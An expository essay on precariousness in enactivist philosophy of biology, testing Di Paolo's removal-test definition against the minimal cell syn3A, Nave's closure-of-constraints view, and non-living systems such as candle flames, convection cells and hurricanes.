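# Precariousness in self-sustaining systems: what it means, whether it has degrees, and whether software can have it

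## What the enactive definition says

Precariousness, in the philosophy of mind and theoretical biology, is the condition of a system whose processes would run down if the rest of the system were gone. The term belongs to enactivism, a family of views that treat mind as something living bodies do in dealing with their surroundings. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that enactivists reject the older view that thinking consists of building and processing representations. Proponents of one branch of enactivism, which starts from biology, hold that a cell or an animal, unlike a stone, has to keep itself going. They call this need precariousness, and hold that it is why food can be good for the cell or animal and poison bad.

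The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo gave the definition in his 2009 paper *Extended Life*. *The Enactive Approach*, a handbook chapter by Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) that reached print in 2014, restates it. The two versions differ slightly, which leads to different answers in some cases.

### The gap in autopoiesis

The enactive definition corrects an older theory. The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined the word autopoiesis for what they took to be the defining property of life. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produce components. Through their interactions, these components continually regenerate the network that produces them. They also make the system a distinct unit in space, as a membrane does for a cell. A crystal growing in a saturated solution also forms by itself and holds together, but it is not autopoietic because it never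 regenerates the processes that formed it.

Maturana and Varela held that autopoiesis has no degrees. A bacterium has it until the moment it dies. This makes autopoiesis a clear criterion for life, but a poor account of what happens before death. A starving bacterium and a well-fed one are equally autopoietic, so the definition cannot explain why the well-fed one is better off. It also doesn't imply that the starving one will swim towards sugar. A system that couldn't compensate for any disturbance would still count as autopoietic until a disturbance destroyed it. Varela wanted to say that sugar matters to the bacterium, and he wrote of major and minor "breakdowns" in autopoiesis, but autopoiesis cannot partly break down if it has no degrees.

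Di Paolo addressed part of the gap by adding adaptivity, a system's capacity to detect and counter tendencies that would lead to its breakdown. An adaptive bacterium responds to falling sugar while it is still fully alive.

This does not settle what kind of thing is at risk of breaking down. Autopoiesis seemed too narrow an answer because, as Thompson and Stapleton point out in *Making Sense of Sense-Making* (2009), an autopoietic system has to produce itself as a spatially bounded whole. Single cells do this, but nervous systems, immune systems and insect colonies do not, although each seems to sustain its own organisation. Varela had already proposed a more general notion, autonomy, in 1979. Thompson and Stapleton hold that autonomy links life to cognition, but its requirements still had to be specified.

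### Operational closure

Varela's answer was operational closure. Defining it precisely requires distinguishing between enabling a process and merely altering it. In Di Paolo and Thompson's example of a thermostat, turning the dial changes the room's temperature but regulation continues, so the dial setting has what they call a contextual effect on the process. Unplugging the air conditioning ends the regulation, so the running machine enables it.

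Now take three processes in a much simplified cell. A membrane keeps catalysts from drifting apart; call this containment. Inside it, catalysed reactions turn nutrients into other molecules; call this metabolism. Some of those molecules patch the membrane, which is repair. Draw an arrow from one process to another wherever stopping the one would stop the other:

- Without containment the catalysts diffuse away and metabolism stops, so an arrow runs from containment to metabolism.
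- Without metabolism there is nothing to patch the membrane with, so an arrow runs from metabolism to repair.
- Without repair the membrane falls apart, so an arrow runs from repair to containment.

Each process now has an arrow arriving from another member of the set and an arrow leaving for another member, and operational closure is nothing more than that. Writing *N* for the set of processes and *q* → *p* for "*q* enables *p*":

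$$\forall p \in N \;\; \exists\, q, r \in N \setminus \{p\} : \; q \to p \;\text{ and }\; p \to r$$

A neighbouring idea in theoretical biology, closure of constraints, applies the same circular pattern to the structures that channel processes.

A network with closure can still exchange matter and energy with its surroundings. Metabolism needs nutrients to arrive from outside but does not enable their arrival, so the nutrient supply is not part of the network. Di Paolo and Thompson make the same point with plants, which depend on the sun although the sun does not depend on them. Heat leaking from the cell into the water is also outside the network, because metabolism produces it but it enables nothing in the network.

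Di Paolo and Thompson regard closure as a discovery about the system, because choosing what to measure does not create or abolish the loop. An observer who measured only the reactions and never looked at the membrane would simply miss it. The line between enabling and altering is less clear than they suggest. In their own account of the cell, the reactions without a membrane would run "at a much different rate or not at all", but the membrane enables the reactions in the strict sense only if they would not run at all without it.

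### Why closure alone was too weak

Closure is easy to achieve. In *Structural coupling and the origin of meaning in a simple cellular automation*, Varela (1988) described Bittorio, a cellular automaton made of 80 cells that all update together, step by step, under a fixed rule. Each cell is either active (1) or inactive (0), and its next state depends on its own state and the states of its two neighbours. Varela closed the system just by joining the ends of the row into a ring, so that no cell took its input from outside. From a random start, some rules drove the whole ring to a uniform state and others produced what looked like noise. Varela was interested in the rules under which the ring settled into stable or repeating patterns.

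He then imagined dropping the ring into a soup of random 0s and 1s, where each cell took on the value of any digit that hit it. Under one rule, a single hit moved the ring from one stable pattern to another and a second hit on the same cell moved it back, so only an odd number of hits left it changed. Under another rule, the ring changed only when two successive hits landed on the same cell. Nobody had programmed Bittorio to pick out odd sequences or pairs. Varela concluded that the ring, through its own closure and its interaction with its surroundings, singled out what was relevant to it. He called this a minimal kind of interpretation and deliberately used the word "meaning".

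A simpler rule of the kind Varela allowed makes the problem easy to see. In a ring of 80 cells, an inactive cell stays inactive, and an active cell stays active only while both its neighbours are active. If every cell starts active, nothing changes. Each cell remains active because of its neighbours, which remain active partly because of it, so the 80 persisting states form an operationally closed set. If one cell is then switched off, inactivity spreads by one cell per step in each direction, and after 40 steps every cell is inactive. The rule still runs unchanged, with every cell reading its neighbours at each step and computing its next state, which is now always 0.

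Di Paolo made this objection in 2009. He granted that Bittorio's patterns might count as operationally closed under a suitable interpretation, as might a self-sustaining pattern of activation in an artificial neural network, where active units keep one another active. But if the relevant processes are the rules that change the states, then the patterns depend on those rules without helping to sustain them. Di Paolo and Thompson call this kind of closure trivial, and they add precariousness to exclude it.

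### The removal test

By Di Paolo's 2009 definition, circumstances are precarious when "isolated constituent processes will tend to run down or extinguish" once the organisation of the system is absent, "in an otherwise equivalent physical situation". An autonomous system is then an operationally closed network under precarious circumstances. The definition converts fairly directly into a test:

1. List the processes in the network and the enabling relations between them.
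2. Pick one process and take away the rest of the network.
3. Keep everything outside the network as it was: the same temperature, the same nutrients, the same light.
4. See whether the chosen process continues.

A network is precarious if each of its processes runs down when tested without the support of the others. The toy cell meets this condition. A membrane that nothing repairs leaks and breaks up, even in a warm broth full of nutrients. Without a membrane, the catalysts disperse through the broth until they rarely meet. Without metabolism, repair has no materials and stops at once.

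In the definition, an "isolated" process is cut off from the network but keeps whatever support the outside world was already giving it, such as nutrients. Removing the nutrients too would not show that the process depends on the network, since nearly any process stops if enough of its support is removed.

"Run down" allows for gradual decline. An unrepaired membrane does not vanish the instant repair stops. But every material process ends eventually, as Di Paolo and Thompson acknowledge, so the test needs a time limit. Di Paolo set none, which leaves the judgement to whoever applies the definition. The natural comparison is with how long the process lasts inside the network. A membrane that would hold for a year without repair, around a cell that lives for a day, would be a poor example of precariousness.

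The phrase about an otherwise equivalent situation matters most, because it requires the surroundings to stay the same when the network is removed. Without that requirement, an experimenter could make any process fail by freezing the broth and then blame the missing network. She could also keep an enzyme working in a test tube for days by topping up its supplies, and wrongly conclude that its activity in the cell did not depend on the cell.

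Bittorio fails the test if the process is the update rule, as Di Paolo intends, because the rule keeps running when the pattern is removed. This may not settle the matter, because the definition lets the observer choose the processes. Suppose the process is instead "cell 17 stays active", under the simple rule above. If all the other cells are turned off, cell 17 becomes inactive at the next step, so the ring passes. The update rule drives the ring, but the laws of chemistry also drive a living cell, and they don't depend on the cell either. A defender of the definition therefore needs a reason to count the update rule among Bittorio's processes but not the laws of chemistry among the living cell's. Beer and Di Paolo (2023), in *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, returned to cellular automata to examine precariousness more carefully, and distinguished systemic, processual and thermodynamic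 fragility.

### What changed in the restatement

For Di Paolo and Thompson, precariousness means that a process in a closed network "will stop or run down" without the enabling relations that the network establishes. Their definition differs from the 2009 one partly in emphasis. In the earlier definition, processes *tend* to run down, while in the later one a process "necessarily stops".

A larger change is that Di Paolo and Thompson build enabling into closure itself. In 2009 Di Paolo had described closure in terms of conditions "affecting the operation" of each process, which mere modulation would satisfy. Precariousness then added the stronger claim that the processes could not continue alone. Di Paolo and Thompson notice that their change makes precariousness look redundant, because each process already stops without the others. They reply that an enabling relation holds only in particular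 circumstances, and that removing a whole network can create new circumstances.

An invented case shows how this could happen. A reaction needs a certain salt. The other processes in its network draw the salt from the surrounding water and deliver it to the reaction, leaving almost none in the water nearby. If only the delivery stops, the reaction stops too, so the network enables it. But if the entire network is removed, salt seeps back into the water until the reaction can run unaided.

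The reaction probably counts as precarious under the 2009 wording, because in an equivalent physical situation the water is still depleted. It is not precarious under the later wording, which refers to the circumstances "created by the absence of the network", because the reaction continues in those circumstances. The later wording seems closer to the question of interest, whether the process could do without its network. The earlier wording is easier to apply because it doesn't require working out how the surroundings would respond.

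Hirota, Saigo and Taguchi (2023), in *Reformalizing the notion of autonomy as closure through category theory*, report Di Paolo and Thompson as saying that the entire system cannot exist if any one of the enabling relations fails. The removal test takes away the network and checks whether a single process stops. Requiring the whole network to fail when any single relation is lost is much more demanding. A cell with two routes for making the same membrane molecule can lose one route and live, so it would not be precarious in this stronger sense, although both routes would stop if the cell were gone. Di Paolo and Thompson explicitly allow for this kind of redundancy, so they probably did not mean the stronger condition.

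### Fragility and the need for energy

Precariousness differs from everyday fragility in that a precarious system would break down even if nothing struck it, once the activity that sustains it stopped. A wine glass is fragile but neither precarious nor autonomous, because it remains a glass without any activity to maintain it. The removal test therefore has no network to remove. A microbe that withstands boiling water is tough but can still be precarious.

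Needing energy is not enough either. A desk fan needs power, but the test keeps the surroundings fixed, so the power stays on. The motor would then turn even without the blades, so dependence runs one way, from the socket to the motor to the blades, and not in a loop. A cell also needs outside energy, but even with all the energy and nutrients it could use, it would fall apart if its processes stopped rebuilding one another.

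### What the concept is for

Enactivists use precariousness to explain how things can go well or badly for a system. *Living systems*, a paper comparing the enactive approach with classical autopoietic theory, notes that talk of purpose and value is usually out of place in explanations of nature, and considers whether living things are an exception. Enactivists argue, roughly, that they are, because every process in an organism is on its way to stopping and continues only because other processes hold off the decline. Some encounters with the world help them do so and others hinder them, whether or not an observer draws the distinction. Thompson, in the discussion under a blog post also titled *The Enactive Approach*, gives the example of bacteria, which move toward sucrose and away from heavy metals. The molecules have their chemical properties regardless, but one is food and the other poison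 only in relation to a metabolism that must keep running. A sceptic can accept all this and still doubt that stopping is *bad* for the thing that stops, since the removal test shows only that it would stop. Precarious closure gives the system something to lose, and Di Paolo uses adaptivity to explain how the system itself can act on the difference between helpful and harmful encounters.

The idea behind this definition goes back to Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher who argued in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966) that metabolism gives an organism a peculiar freedom. The organism's matter changes constantly while its form persists, so it does not depend on any particular bit of matter. But it must always take in new matter, and it is free only as long as it does. Jonas called this "needful freedom". Di Paolo adopted the idea and also uses precariousness to argue against functionalism, the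 view that what a system is made of does not matter so long as its parts play the right causal roles.

Jonas thought that both the abilities of living things and the risks they face had grown over the history of life. An animal can perceive food or danger at a distance and move accordingly, which a plant cannot, but it also needs more energy and can die in new ways. Di Paolo adds the example of the water boatman, an insect that traps a bubble of air against its body and breathes from it underwater. The bubble lets the insect stay down far longer, but breathing from it is riskier than breathing at the surface.

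As Di Paolo retells Jonas, animals gained more freedom and became more precarious as a result. Degrees of precariousness are hard to reconcile with the definition, because the removal test gives a yes or a no for each process, and a bacterium passes it as fully as an insect does. Either Jonas's comparison is about something else, such as the number of ways an organism can be harmed or killed, or the definition needs a scale that Di Paolo did not give it.

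## A living cell

The toy cell passes the removal test partly because it has only three processes, chosen to form a loop. A real cell runs hundreds of reactions, and some of its molecules last a minute while others can outlast the cell. The easiest real cell to check is JCVI-syn3A, a bacterium with fewer genes than any known natural organism that grows and divides on its own. Researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute started from *Mycoplasma mycoides*, a parasite of ruminants. They designed a genome without most of the genes that the bacterium did not need in the laboratory, synthesised it, and transplanted it into a cell of a related species, which then ran on the new genome.

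Breuer, Earnest and colleagues (2019), in *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell*, count 493 genes in syn3A, of which 452 code for proteins. The cell is a sphere about 400 nanometres across, and in their growth experiment the population doubled every 105 minutes. *Kinetic Modeling of the Genetic Information Processes in a Minimal Cell* sorts the protein-coding genes by function: 212 handle genetic information, 143 handle metabolism and transport, and 6 handle processes such as division. The remaining 91 have no clear function, so nobody can yet map the cell's whole network, although its main loop is well understood.

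### From ribosomes to membrane and back

Ribosomes are the molecular machines that make proteins. Each ribosome reads a messenger RNA (mRNA), a temporary copy of a gene, and joins amino acids in the order the copy specifies. Thornburg, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental behaviors emerge from simulations of a living minimal cell*, built a computer model of syn3A from laboratory data, including electron-microscope images that showed 503 ribosomes in one small cell.

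Some of the resulting proteins are enzymes that break down glucose to produce ATP, the molecule that powers most of the cell's other work. Syn3A cannot use oxygen to extract more energy from its food, so it depends on this pathway for its ATP. Thornburg and colleagues estimate that a young cell makes about 35,000 ATP molecules per second. Other enzymes use ATP to load amino acids onto the carriers that bring them to the ribosomes. The ribosomes therefore depend on both groups of enzymes, which they also make.

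Without the membrane, ATP, enzymes and ribosomes would drift apart. The membrane in turn depends on ribosomes to make its embedded proteins, which cover slightly more than half of its surface in the model, and on enzymes to make some of its lipids. *A tuneable minimal cell membrane reveals that two lipid species suffice* describes how syn3A takes fatty chains from lipids in the surrounding medium and uses them to build two other lipids. Ribosomes also make the protein parts of new ribosomes.

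The removal test on a ribosome leaves the warm medium, with its glucose and amino acids, unchanged. The ribosome would still have amino acids around it but no loaded carriers or energy, so it would stop working. The enzymes and the membrane would fail for the same reasons as in the toy cell.

A small loop within syn3A's metabolism shows why a plentiful environment is not enough. To import a glucose molecule, the cell attaches a phosphate group to it, which it takes from a molecule called PEP. The cell gets PEP only by breaking down glucose. Each glucose yields two molecules of PEP, one of which is needed to import the next glucose. The genome's designers had removed the gene for an enzyme that could have done the job another way. Thornburg and colleagues therefore assume that a cell without PEP can no longer take up glucose, however much is outside.

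Biologists sometimes break cells open, collect the contents and check whether the ribosomes still make protein in a tube. Sakai, Deich and colleagues (2022), in *Traditional protocols and optimization methods lead to absent expression*, tried standard methods for this on syn3A and a close relative and got no protein. A later paper, *Cell-Free Expression System Derived from a Near-Minimal Synthetic Bacterium*, presents a system made from syn3A that does produce protein. Neither result settles the removal test. The failure may only reflect poor preparation, and in a system that works, the experimenters supply the energy that the cell's metabolism would otherwise provide.

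### Knocking out one gene at a time

A different experiment gives better evidence about the arrows. Breuer and colleagues used transposons, pieces of DNA that insert themselves into a chromosome at random and usually disable the gene they land in. They let the altered cells grow and compete through several transfers to fresh medium, and checked which genes carried insertions. They classed a gene as essential if hardly any cells with a damaged copy of it turned up even at the start. If such cells were common at first but rare by the fourth transfer, they called the gene quasi-essential, because the cell could live without it but grew more slowly.

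In the map of the cell's metabolism, 68% of the genes were essential and another 24% were quasi-essential. Losing an essential gene stops the cell from growing, while losing a quasi-essential one changes how fast it grows. This difference is close to the enactive distinction between enabling and altering. Redundancy complicates the comparison, as it did for the cell with two routes to the same membrane molecule.

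But the experiment removes one part to see whether the whole survives, which is the reverse of the removal test. A car won't run without spark plugs, but the spark plugs will last for years on a shelf. To find out whether a cell's parts are like spark plugs, we need to know how long they last.

### How long the parts last

If a cell stops replacing some kind of molecule, and each copy is equally likely to break down in any given minute, the number left after time *t* is

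$$N(t) = N_0 \times 2^{-t/h}$$

where *N*₀ is the number at the start and *h* is the half-life, the time in which half of the copies disappear.

Breuer and colleagues base their half-lives for syn3A on data from its relatives. Their average for proteins, 25 hours, comes from measurements in *Mycoplasma pneumoniae*. They estimate about one minute for mRNA by assuming that it breaks down as fast as in that species, and compare this with two minutes measured in another mycoplasma. mRNA can also be very short-lived outside the mycoplasmas. *Genome-Wide Analysis of RNA Decay in the Cyanobacterium Synechococcus* reports a median half-life of 0.97 minutes, measured by blocking the production of new RNA with an antibiotic and sampling the cells for ten minutes. The formula above fitted most of the roughly 3,000 genes that could be analysed.

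Thornburg and colleagues start their model cell with 200 mRNA molecules. For a protein, take aldolase, an enzyme that splits a sugar in two during the breakdown of glucose. Breuer and colleagues found an average of 227 copies per cell, although Thornburg and colleagues suspect that the true number is higher. With no replacement, the formula gives:

| | Start | 5 minutes | 105 minutes | 25 hours | 1 week |
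| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All mRNA (half-life 1 minute) | 200 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Aldolase (half-life 25 hours) | 227 | 226 | 216 | 114 | 2 |

After 105 minutes, the time a healthy population takes to double, the cell would have lost all its messenger RNA but only about 5% of its aldolase. ATP would run out much faster. If syn3A keeps ATP at about 3 millimolar, a plausible concentration for a bacterium, a cell of this size holds about 60,000 molecules of it. At 35,000 molecules per second, the cell would use them up in less than two seconds.

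If a cell's parts stopped supporting one another, the cell would lose its energy within seconds, its messages within minutes, and most of its enzymes only after days. The natural time limit for the removal test is how long the process lasts inside the network, so the loss of energy is much better evidence of precariousness than the slow loss of enzymes.

Replacing what decays can be a small part of a growing cell's building work. While the population doubles, a cell that starts with 227 copies of aldolase has to make about 243 more. Of these, 227 provide for the second daughter cell and only 16 replace copies that broke down. Without growth, the cell would only have to make replacements. *Global protein turnover quantification in Escherichia coli reveals cytoplasmic recycling* separates breakdown from dilution by growth in another bacterium, *E. coli*. The protein OmpF showed no active breakdown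 and became scarcer only because growth diluted it, while RpoS had a half-life much shorter than the time the cells took to double. The average protein half-life of 25 hours in syn3A may conceal similar differences.

### Decay that the cell carries out

A more serious problem with using these half-lives in the removal test is that they describe how fast molecules disappear in a working cell, and the cell itself causes much of that loss. Syn3A has enzymes that cut up mRNA and others that cut up proteins. Breuer and colleagues assume that dismantling one average protein uses 225 ATP. They estimate that the cell spends more than four-fifths of the energy it needs apart from growth on breaking down and remaking its own proteins and RNA.

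This destruction seems to be useful. *Selectively advantageous instability in biotic and pre-biotic systems* notes that syn3A still has its protein-cutting and RNA-cutting enzymes even though its makers removed so much else, and suggests that these enzymes clear away damaged molecules. *Protein quality control and regulated proteolysis in the genome‐reduced organism Mycoplasma pneumoniae* reports that almost all the protein-cutting enzymes inside the *M. pneumoniae* cell are essential for its survival.

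But if the network itself breaks down a component, removing the network also removes the cause of the breakdown. An mRNA molecule that lasts a minute inside syn3A could last far longer in clean water. Its short half-life therefore doesn't show that it would break down without the cell, and may even suggest the opposite.

The enactive definition still holds because it concerns processes, and the relevant process is the reading of the mRNA. That process stops when the ribosomes and the energy are gone, even if the molecule is intact.

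The distinction between molecule and process matters even more for DNA. Researchers have recovered DNA from bones many thousands of years old, so the molecule can far outlast a bacterium. If the test were about molecules, DNA would fail it on any reasonable time limit, whereas the copying and reading of DNA would pass because both stop almost immediately without enzymes and ATP. Preserving an accurate sequence from one generation to the next is an intermediate case. It needs continual work, and Syn3A, for instance, has an enzyme that destroys a faulty building block before it can get into new DNA. But this process occurs in a lineage of cells, and its failure might take many generations to show.

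A defender of the enactive definition can therefore say that DNA is not a problem, because the network consists of processes and DNA is not a process. This is correct, but it means the definition does not cover the structures that the processes depend on.

### Closure of constraints

The philosopher Kathryn Nave (2022), in *Every body’s gotta eat*, thinks those structures are what matters. She adopts closure of constraints, an alternative developed by the theoretical biologists Maël Montévil, Matteo Mossio and Alvaro Moreno. A constraint is a structure that channels a process while staying unchanged over the time the process takes. The cylinder of a steam engine is a constraint because it turns the expansion of hot gas into the motion of a piston and is still there afterwards. An enzyme is also a constraint, since it speeds up a reaction and comes out of it unchanged.

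Nothing stays unchanged for ever, so whether something is a constraint depends on the timescale. The account uses two:

- Over a short time, τ₁, the enzyme catalyses a reaction and does not change.
- Over a longer time, τ₂, the enzyme degrades, and a ribosome has to assemble a new one from amino acids. The ribosome is the constraint on that second process, and it needs replacing too.

For aldolase, Breuer and colleagues cite a rate of 2.95 reactions per second from another bacterium's version of the enzyme, so τ₁ is about a third of a second. At that rate, a copy that lasted 25 hours would carry out about 265,000 reactions. The true figure may be higher, since the cited rate is too slow for the amount of sugar that syn3A has to process in their model. An mRNA molecule is also unchanged by use, but in Thornburg and colleagues' model the cell translates each one only about four times on average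 before destroying it.

Closure of constraints has the same form as operational closure, but its members are structures rather than processes. Each constraint in the set depends on another member and has another member depending on it. In syn3A, aldolase depends on the ribosomes that make it, and the ribosomes depend on enzymes that help make their components.

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) conclude in *A Matter of Time* that this kind of self-dependence exists only over time, because constraints act, decay and regenerate at different speeds. Someone who watched syn3A for one second would see fixed machinery processing sugar. They would have to watch for hours or days to see that the machinery depends on its own products.

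DNA is also a difficult case. It is clearly a constraint, since the cell reads it without using it up. It certainly depends on the cell's network to come into existence, because enzymes must make a new copy for each division. But precariousness is about needing the network to stay in existence, and DNA depends on it only weakly for that.

### Nave's case against closure among processes

Nave objects that the enactive definition mentions only processes, although every process in a network runs on some structure. A set of processes can therefore satisfy the definition even if the structures would last indefinitely without them. In that case only the activity is at risk, and someone could stop it, leave the parts alone, and start it again later. She argues that certain machines and even weather systems meet the definition in this way, although few people would say they have purposes.

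A cell is different, she argues, because its activity also maintains what makes that activity possible. She writes that a cell has "not only dependence of activity upon activity but of existence upon activity". Unlike a machine, a cell that stops begins to lose what it would need to start again.

An enactivist can reply that making an enzyme is also a process, and add ribosome assembly and membrane repair to the list. The toy cell did include repair. Nave anticipates a version of this reply, since on her own account constraints are slow processes. She answers that process closure still leaves the structures in the background, as if they stood outside the flow of matter and energy. That seems too strong for syn3A, where any reasonable list of processes would include making proteins. A weaker version of her point holds, because the definition permits an observer to include the rebuilding of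 structures but doesn't require it. The two kinds of closure give the same answer for a cell, but differ on which other systems qualify.

Di Paolo's account is also closer to Nave's than her criticism suggests. In 2009 he described a precarious system as fighting the decay of its material support, which is a claim about what the system is made of as well as what it does. This fits his use of precariousness against functionalism, because the material would matter much less if an organism's parts were permanent and only its activity could lapse. Nave is right about the wording of the definition, especially the later version he wrote with Thompson, which says only that a *process* will stop or run down. Her criticism is weaker if she means that enactivists overlooked material decay, since Di Paolo had the idea, though he left it out of the definition.

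Nave's alternative also has difficulties when applied to syn3A. She writes that a cell deprived of matter and energy will irreparably disintegrate, and calls its enzymes inherently unstable. But the 25-hour half-life of syn3A's proteins mostly reflects breakdown by protein-cutting enzymes that need ATP. Without energy, this breakdown would slow or stop, leaving only spontaneous damage, which may take longer. Her contrast between cells and machines probably still holds, because wiring lasts for decades without power and a bacterium's proteins generally do not. But the contrast depends on how long the parts last after the activity stops, which half-lives from living cells do not measure.

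### Precariousness as a tension

Some enactivists attribute precariousness primarily to a conflict between two things an organism must do, rather than to decay. In *Pregnant Agencies*, Martínez Quintero and De Jaegher (2020) write that an organism must let in matter and energy for self-production, but must also keep itself separate from its surroundings, which they call self-distinction. Complete success at either would be fatal, because an organism open to everything would dissolve into its environment, and one with an impenetrable wall would run out of materials.

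They take this picture from work by Di Paolo, Buhrmann and Barandiaran, and use it to describe the first days of a human embryo. They place the early embryo, a ball of cells that can each still become any type of cell, near the open extreme. It then forms an outer layer and moves back towards closure. On their view, an organism never resolves the conflict and has to keep managing it by acting.

Syn3A shows how much energy this management takes. It has lost the ability to make most of its own building blocks, so it must import them. Thornburg and colleagues estimate that this transport uses about 5,000 ATP molecules per second, twice as many as the cell uses to load amino acids onto their carriers. The cell also uses roughly a tenth of its ATP to pump out protons, which leak back in through the membrane. A tighter membrane would reduce the energy needed for pumping but might shut out nutrients,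 while a leakier one would let in more of everything and let out some of what the cell had made.

The tension adds a problem that decay alone cannot explain. A version of syn3A with indestructible enzymes and lipids would need no repairs, but to grow or even to keep running, it would still have to let glucose in without letting ATP out. The tension also explains why an organism must do something about its condition, while a half-life only indicates how long it has.

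The same example shows why the tension cannot replace decay. If the indestructible cell closed its membrane completely, it would use up its ATP and stop, with every part intact. Opening the membrane and supplying some ATP might start it again. The cell would have failed to balance openness and closure, but it would not have died the way a bacterium does. Nave would therefore have good reason to classify it with the machines.

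## A candle flame, the water cycle and a power-grid control centre

Nave objected that too many things satisfy the enactive definition. To check this, we can apply the removal test to systems that nobody thinks are alive. A candle is the usual first example.

### The flame

Heat from a candle flame melts the wax below it. The liquid wax climbs the wick, where more heat turns it into vapour. The vapour mixes with air and burns, and the burning produces the heat. Vaporising therefore enables burning, which enables heating, which enables vaporising, in a closed loop of the same kind as the toy cell's.

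The removal test takes away only the burning and leaves the candle, the room and the air as they are. The wick gives off vapour for only a few more seconds, visible as a trail of white smoke, and the pool of wax hardens a few minutes later. Removing the vapour instead leaves nothing to burn, and the hot gas cools at once. Every process in the loop stops within minutes, though the candle could have burned for hours. The flame passes the test about as clearly as a bacterium's energy supply does.

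A candle flame can lose nearly all its heat to the room and still melt and vaporise the wax it needs to keep burning. Burning a gram of paraffin wax releases roughly 45 kilojoules, while melting and vaporising that gram takes only one or two.

In *Interactive Knowing*, a paper on how mental states can be about things, Bickhard uses a candle flame to distinguish two kinds of stability. An atom is stable because breaking it up takes energy, and it stays as it is even when cut off from everything else. A flame is a dissipative structure, a pattern that is stable only while it exchanges matter and energy with its surroundings, so it goes out under a glass jar.

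Some dissipative structures depend entirely on outside support. Bickhard, in *Function, Anticipation, Representation*, describes a chemical bath that electric pumps keep topped up from external tanks. The reactions in the bath stop without the pumps, but they do nothing to keep the pumps running. A candle flame, by contrast, helps maintain the conditions it needs. It stays hot enough for wax vapour to burn, melts and vaporises its fuel, and creates an air current that brings in oxygen and carries away waste gases. Bickhard calls such a system "self-maintenant".

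The case for including the air current in the loop is weaker than the case for the other processes. Astronauts have lit candles in orbit, where hot air does not rise, and the flames were small, dim and round, fed by oxygen that drifted in. The loop of heat, wax and vapour closed without an air current there, so on Earth the current may only change how a candle burns.

Bickhard then bases an account of function on self-maintenance. Anything that helps a self-maintaining system persist has a function for that system, so drawing in oxygen has a function for the flame, much as pumping blood has one for an animal. He admits that this notion of function is thin in the simplest cases. He also says that the system need not have any interest in its own existence, as long as its existence makes a difference to what happens in the world. Enactivists require more, because they hold that things go well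 or badly *for* the organism.

Bickhard draws his own line beyond simple self-maintenance, at systems that can switch between ways of maintaining themselves as conditions change. He calls these recursively self-maintenant. A candle flame can only burn, and it has no alternative when the wax runs out. A bacterium keeps swimming while the sugar around it is increasing and tumbles into a new direction when the sugar starts to fall. This criterion is close to Di Paolo's adaptivity, and both exclude the flame from the class of things that act, though not from the class of precarious things.

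### Convection cells and hurricanes

When a thin layer of liquid is heated gently from below, heat passes upwards by conduction, without the liquid circulating. *The self-organizing fractal theory as a universal discovery method* describes how the liquid starts to circulate once the temperature difference between bottom and top exceeds a critical value, and heat then crosses the layer much faster. Warm liquid rises, cools at the surface and sinks again, in a pattern of rolls known as convection cells.

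Rising and sinking depend on each other, because liquid can't keep rising unless other liquid takes its place. This looks like closure, but if someone stirs the layer until the rolls disappear and leaves the heater on, the rolls come back. Above the critical value, the slightest disturbance sets the liquid turning. A flame that someone blows out doesn't come back, even though the wax and air are still there, and neither does a bacterium that someone has broken open in warm broth.

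This affects the removal test, because without sinking, rising stops only while something keeps suppressing the rolls. Convection cells arguably fail to meet the later wording of the definition, which lets the surroundings respond to the network's absence, because the whole network starts up again. Rising and sinking depend on the heater much more than on each other.

A hurricane is more like the flame. Wind evaporates water from a warm sea, the vapour condenses as the air rises inside the storm, and the condensation releases heat. The heated air rises faster, which lowers the pressure at the surface and draws in more wind across the water. A warm sea is not enough to start a hurricane, which needs an existing disturbance to grow from, as a candle needs a match. If the storm broke up over the same warm sea, evaporation would continue at its ordinary rate, but the violent winds and towering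 clouds would die away.

### Does a flame secure its own conditions?

Nave does not want to attribute purposes to candle flames or tornadoes, and she borrows an argument from the theoretical biologists Kepa Ruiz-Mirazo and Alvaro Moreno for treating them differently from cells. A self-organising system appears when its boundary conditions (outside circumstances such as a heat source or a container) are right. It has no influence over those conditions, so it disappears as soon as they fail. A cell, by contrast, maintains some of the conditions it depends on by building a membrane and importing food.

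The argument works well for convection cells. They do nothing to keep the heater running, and by moving heat faster they tend to reduce the temperature difference that drives them. It works less well for the flame, because most of Bickhard's description lists conditions that the flame does maintain: its temperature, its supply of liquid wax and, on Earth, its supply of fresh air. A forest fire goes further, drying out the trees ahead of it and throwing embers onto new fuel.

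Nave's second argument is about timescales. She holds that in a simple self-organising system, a single constraint and the process that renews it depend on each other. A cell, by contrast, has constraints at several levels. Its enzymes act within a fraction of a second, while its membrane changes slowly and preserves the conditions the enzymes need to work. The slower constraint can also correct the faster processes. For instance, if a cell's metabolism raises the pressure inside it, the stretched membrane can become more permeable, let waste out faster and lower the pressure.

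But a candle also has something like a slower constraint, a structure that the flame both produces and depends on. In his lectures on the candle, published in 1861, Michael Faraday pointed out that the air rushing up towards the flame cools the outer edge of the wax, while the flame melts the middle. This forms a cup with a solid rim that holds the liquid fuel around the wick. The flame keeps remaking the cup as the candle burns down, and without the cup the wax would run down the side.

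The flame lacks everything else a cell has at that level. It makes neither its wick nor its wax. When it goes out, the cup hardens and stays ready for the next match, whereas nothing repairs a dead cell's membrane. The difference Nave is after does exist, but I think it lies in whether the slow structures are precarious and remade, and the number of timescales is a poor guide to that.

### A difference of degree?

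Others think it is a mistake to look for a sharp line. In *Enactivism and the Origins of Life*, Nathaniel Virgo, who models the origin of life and has worked on self-sustaining chemical systems, denies that life is special and regards it as an extreme case of something common in non-living nature. He says that two properties enactivists regard as defining life also occur in non-living things such as hurricanes and sand dunes. These are precariousness, which he describes as the possibility of death, and individuation, the capacity of organisms to form themselves into distinct individuals in space.

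The hurricane has both properties. The sand dune is a good example of individuation, since wind gathers loose grains into separate hills that keep their shape as they travel. It is a doubtful example of precariousness, because the dune stays where it is when the wind drops.

Virgo wants a continuum because life had to start somewhere. If the first living system was the first to satisfy a strict definition, the definition is of little use for describing what came before it. He would rather ask how physical systems could gain complexity and precariousness step by step until they resembled a cell.

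Heylighen, Beigi and Busseniers (2022), in *The role of self-maintaining resilient reaction networks*, propose a scale of resilience, meaning the range of disturbances a system can withstand. On their account, flames and convection cells maintain themselves as living things do, but are much less resilient. Living systems gained resilience through mechanisms such as negative feedback, stores of resources, and alternative pathways to the same product.

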